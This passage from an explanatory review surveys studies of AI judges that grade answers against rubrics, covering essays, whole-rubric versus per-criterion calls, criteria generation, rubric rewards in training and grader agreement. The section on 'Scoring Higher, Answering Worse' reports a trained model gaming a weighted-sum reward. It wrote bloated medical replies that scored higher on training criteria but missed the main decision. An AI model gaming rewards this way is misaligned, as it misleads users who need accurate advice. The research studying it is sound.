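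Huynh and colleagues applied a stricter rule to student essays. One essay beats another only if it scores at least as well on every criterion and better on at least one. An essay with scores of 5, 5, 5, 5 and 2 does not beat one with five 3s, although most teachers would probably prefer the first. On three essay tasks, GPT-4o's overall scores agreed with the human overall scores at 0.44, 0.70 and 0.63. Its scores on the separate criteria, combined by this rule, reached 0.28, 0.67 and 0.59. Adding example essays and more context raised these to 0.40, 0.68 and 0.64 and closed most of the gap.

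The researchers chose the strict rule because the criteria did not fully match the overall grade. For one task, people giving an overall score were told to ignore spelling and grammar errors, but the separate criteria included a score for "conventions". No rule for combining scores can fully correct for criteria that measure something different from the overall grade.

### Separate calls and newer models

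Newer AI graders seem to lose much less accuracy when they judge all the criteria together. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on nine sets of work that people had already graded. The models judged either one criterion per call or the whole rubric in one call. Either way, they gave a verdict on every criterion, so the study measures the effect of separate calls, not the effect of asking for a single overall score.

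The study's main question was whether decision models, which are cheaper and return only probabilities for a fixed set of answers, could replace these graders. The decision models' verdicts stayed the same throughout, so both ways of using the graders can be compared against them. The graders' accuracy differed significantly from that of a decision model called Jev in 8 of 27 comparisons when they judged criteria separately, and in 7 of 27 when they read the whole rubric. For another decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the counts were 13 and 14.

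This suggests the two ways of grading are about equally accurate, although similar counts could hide differences on particular sets. Reading the whole rubric at once cost about 45% less for the OpenAI and Google models. These graders reason before they answer, which may be why they avoided GPT-4o's bias toward "yes", but no one has tested this explanation directly.

Scoring each criterion in a separate call also did not remove the errors that AI graders share. On all seven sets with graded scales, the graders agreed with one another more than with people, whether they scored one criterion at a time or the whole rubric at once. When Jev was confidently wrong, the graders gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time with separate calls and 97% with the whole rubric. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened about half the time.

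Such an error occurred in the grading of essays by English learners. Human raters gave one of the top two levels in 36% of cases, but neither Jev nor any of the three graders did so in more than about 4%. If a grader is too strict on every criterion, averaging the criteria leaves the total too low. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the human raters may have followed conventions that the written criteria did not mention, such as reserving the lowest levels for much weaker essays than the wording implies.

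### Finding criteria that separate good answers from bad

The strongest results for per-criterion grading come from Recursive Rubric Decomposition, a method that puts a great deal of work into the criteria (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026, *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*). An AI model reads the task and eight sample answers and proposes criteria. If more than two of the answers satisfy a criterion, it is too broad to separate them well, so the model splits it into finer ones. The system discards criteria that overlap with others or favor a weak model's answers over a strong model's. It stops after 15 rejections and weights the remaining criteria.

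The table shows how often two judges picked the better of two answers in JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs that covers knowledge, reasoning, math and programming. Guessing would score 50%.

| Criteria given to the judge | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 57.4% |
| Written from the task alone | 42.9% | 41.5% |
| Written from the task and sample answers | 66.8% | 56.0% |
| Recursive decomposition, equal weights | 70.0% | 61.1% |
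| Recursive decomposition, weights adjusted for correlation | 73.3% | 64.8% |

Criteria written from the task alone made both judges worse than guessing. Ties may explain part of this, since two answers that satisfy the same broad criteria get the same total. The recursive method addresses this by splitting broad criteria, which raises the average number of criteria from about 7 to about 20.

The adjusted weights matter because overlapping criteria add little information. By the formula for averages in the theory section, k equally noisy criteria whose errors have a correlation of r are worth

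k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) r)

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.3, 7 criteria are worth 2.5 independent ones and 20 are worth only 3.0. Adjusting the weights raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 3.3 points over equal weights, though that is only about 12 of the 350 pairs.

The method also gives the judge more information, as in the forecasting trial with researched subquestions. Half of the sample answers came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model than GPT-4o. On a math problem, criteria based on those answers may reveal the correct solution. When all the sample answers came from GPT-4o, accuracy fell from 73.3% to 62.3%, still above the 55.6% without criteria. A fairer control would show the judge the same sample answers and ask for an overall verdict.

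The result on a larger set is more relevant to open-ended work. On about 10,000 pairs of chatbot replies that people had compared, GPT-4o chose the reply people preferred 67.1% of the time without criteria and 73.7% with the full method. With criteria written from sample answers but without the recursive steps, the rate was 64.7%, lower than with no criteria. The quality of the criteria therefore seems to matter more than having criteria at all.

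Achieving this quality takes many extra judgments. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce the method on 1,147 pairs of answers. Building the criteria took 273,232 judgments of sample answers, or about 238 per pair, before the grading began.

### Fixed weights or an overall score

Developers also use AI graders to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of producing the score from 7 to 20 criteria written for each question. In the first, the grader judged each criterion separately, and a program added up the results using fixed weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones and 0.3 for optional ones. In the second, the grader saw all the criteria together and gave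 one score from 1 to 10.

Letting the grader consider all the criteria and make a single judgment produced the best models overall. This resembles the last step of the mediating assessments protocol. Gunjal and colleagues describe fixed weights as easier to interpret but brittle.

The criteria themselves still helped. The table shows how models trained with different overall scores did on HealthBench, a test in which graders assess medical conversations against criteria written by physicians.

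| What the grader saw during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| The answer alone | 23.9% |
| The answer and a reference answer | 31.7% |
| The answer and criteria written without a reference | 32.0% |
| The answer and criteria written from a reference | 35.9% |

Listing criteria without a reference answer helped about as much as showing the grader a reference answer, and listing criteria written from the reference answer helped more. However, HealthBench also scores answers by criteria, so it may favor models that learned from criteria.

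*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows how using a fixed sum of criterion scores can go wrong in training. Suppose a rubric for a question about a baby's fever has ten equally weighted criteria, one of which is to tell the parent clearly when to seek urgent care. An answer that meets the other nine but omits this advice still scores 90%. Training can then reward long answers that cover many minor points but omit or bury the most important one.

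The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on medical questions with a weighted sum as the reward. Its score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on detailed criteria like those used in training, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set of physicians' criteria for whether the answer gets the main decision right. When a parent wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model's reply ran to more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

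Changing only the rule for combining criteria recovered part of the loss. Having the grader give one score for the whole list recovered nearly 40% of it. Grouping the criteria, and counting a group only if the answer met every criterion in it, recovered about a third. Cutting the answers' length by 42% made no difference, so length alone did not cause the loss.

An AI judge, not physicians, applied the physicians' criteria, but other comparisons also suggest that the medical answers got worse. Two AI judges that saw no criteria preferred the untrained model's medical answers in 66% and 94% of pairs, though both strongly preferred the trained model's creative and other writing. A weighted sum seems most harmful when no number of minor merits can make up for missing a single important requirement.

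### Agreement among graders and agreement with people

Yes-or-no criteria can make AI graders much more consistent with one another. *Prosa* had three AI judges rank 16 models on Brazilian Portuguese chats. With overall scores, the two judges that differed most gave the same rank to only 7 of the 16 models. With yes-or-no criteria, they agreed on 14. After the researchers removed poor criteria, all three judges agreed on every rank.

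The improvement is small in absolute terms because the rankings from overall scores already had an average correlation of 0.986. The researchers also used the same judges' verdicts on the same models to choose which criteria to remove. GPT-5.2, one of the 16 models, wrote the criteria after seeing sample answers that included its own, so the judges may agree partly because they all apply GPT-5.2's standard for a good reply. The study did not compare the rankings with human rankings.

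Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested whether making AI graders agree more with each other also brings their scores closer to people's. They split rubrics into smaller criteria and had five AI judges from three companies apply them. One of the judges, Claude Opus 5.5, then rewrote the criteria on which the five disagreed most, without seeing any human scores. As a control, it also rewrote an equal number of other criteria chosen at random.

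For news summaries, rewriting the disputed criteria raised agreement among the judges from 0.58 to 0.65 on Krippendorff's α, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement with human experts, measured by Kendall's τ, changed by −0.007 (95% interval −0.037 to +0.021), so a large gain on that measure is unlikely, at least for these summaries.

For example, suppose a rubric asks whether a summary is "well organized", and the judges disagree about what this means. If the new version asks whether the summary follows the order of the article, they will agree more often. But the experts may have been considering whether the most important fact comes first, and the new wording would then make all the judges wrong in the same way.

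On the other two sets, medical conversations and chatbot dialogues, the rewriting had no clear effect on how well the judges agreed with one another or with the experts. On the summaries, rewriting the randomly chosen criteria did little to make the judges agree with one another. It left them slightly closer to the experts than rewriting the disputed criteria did (0.516 against 0.494), but this difference could be due to chance.
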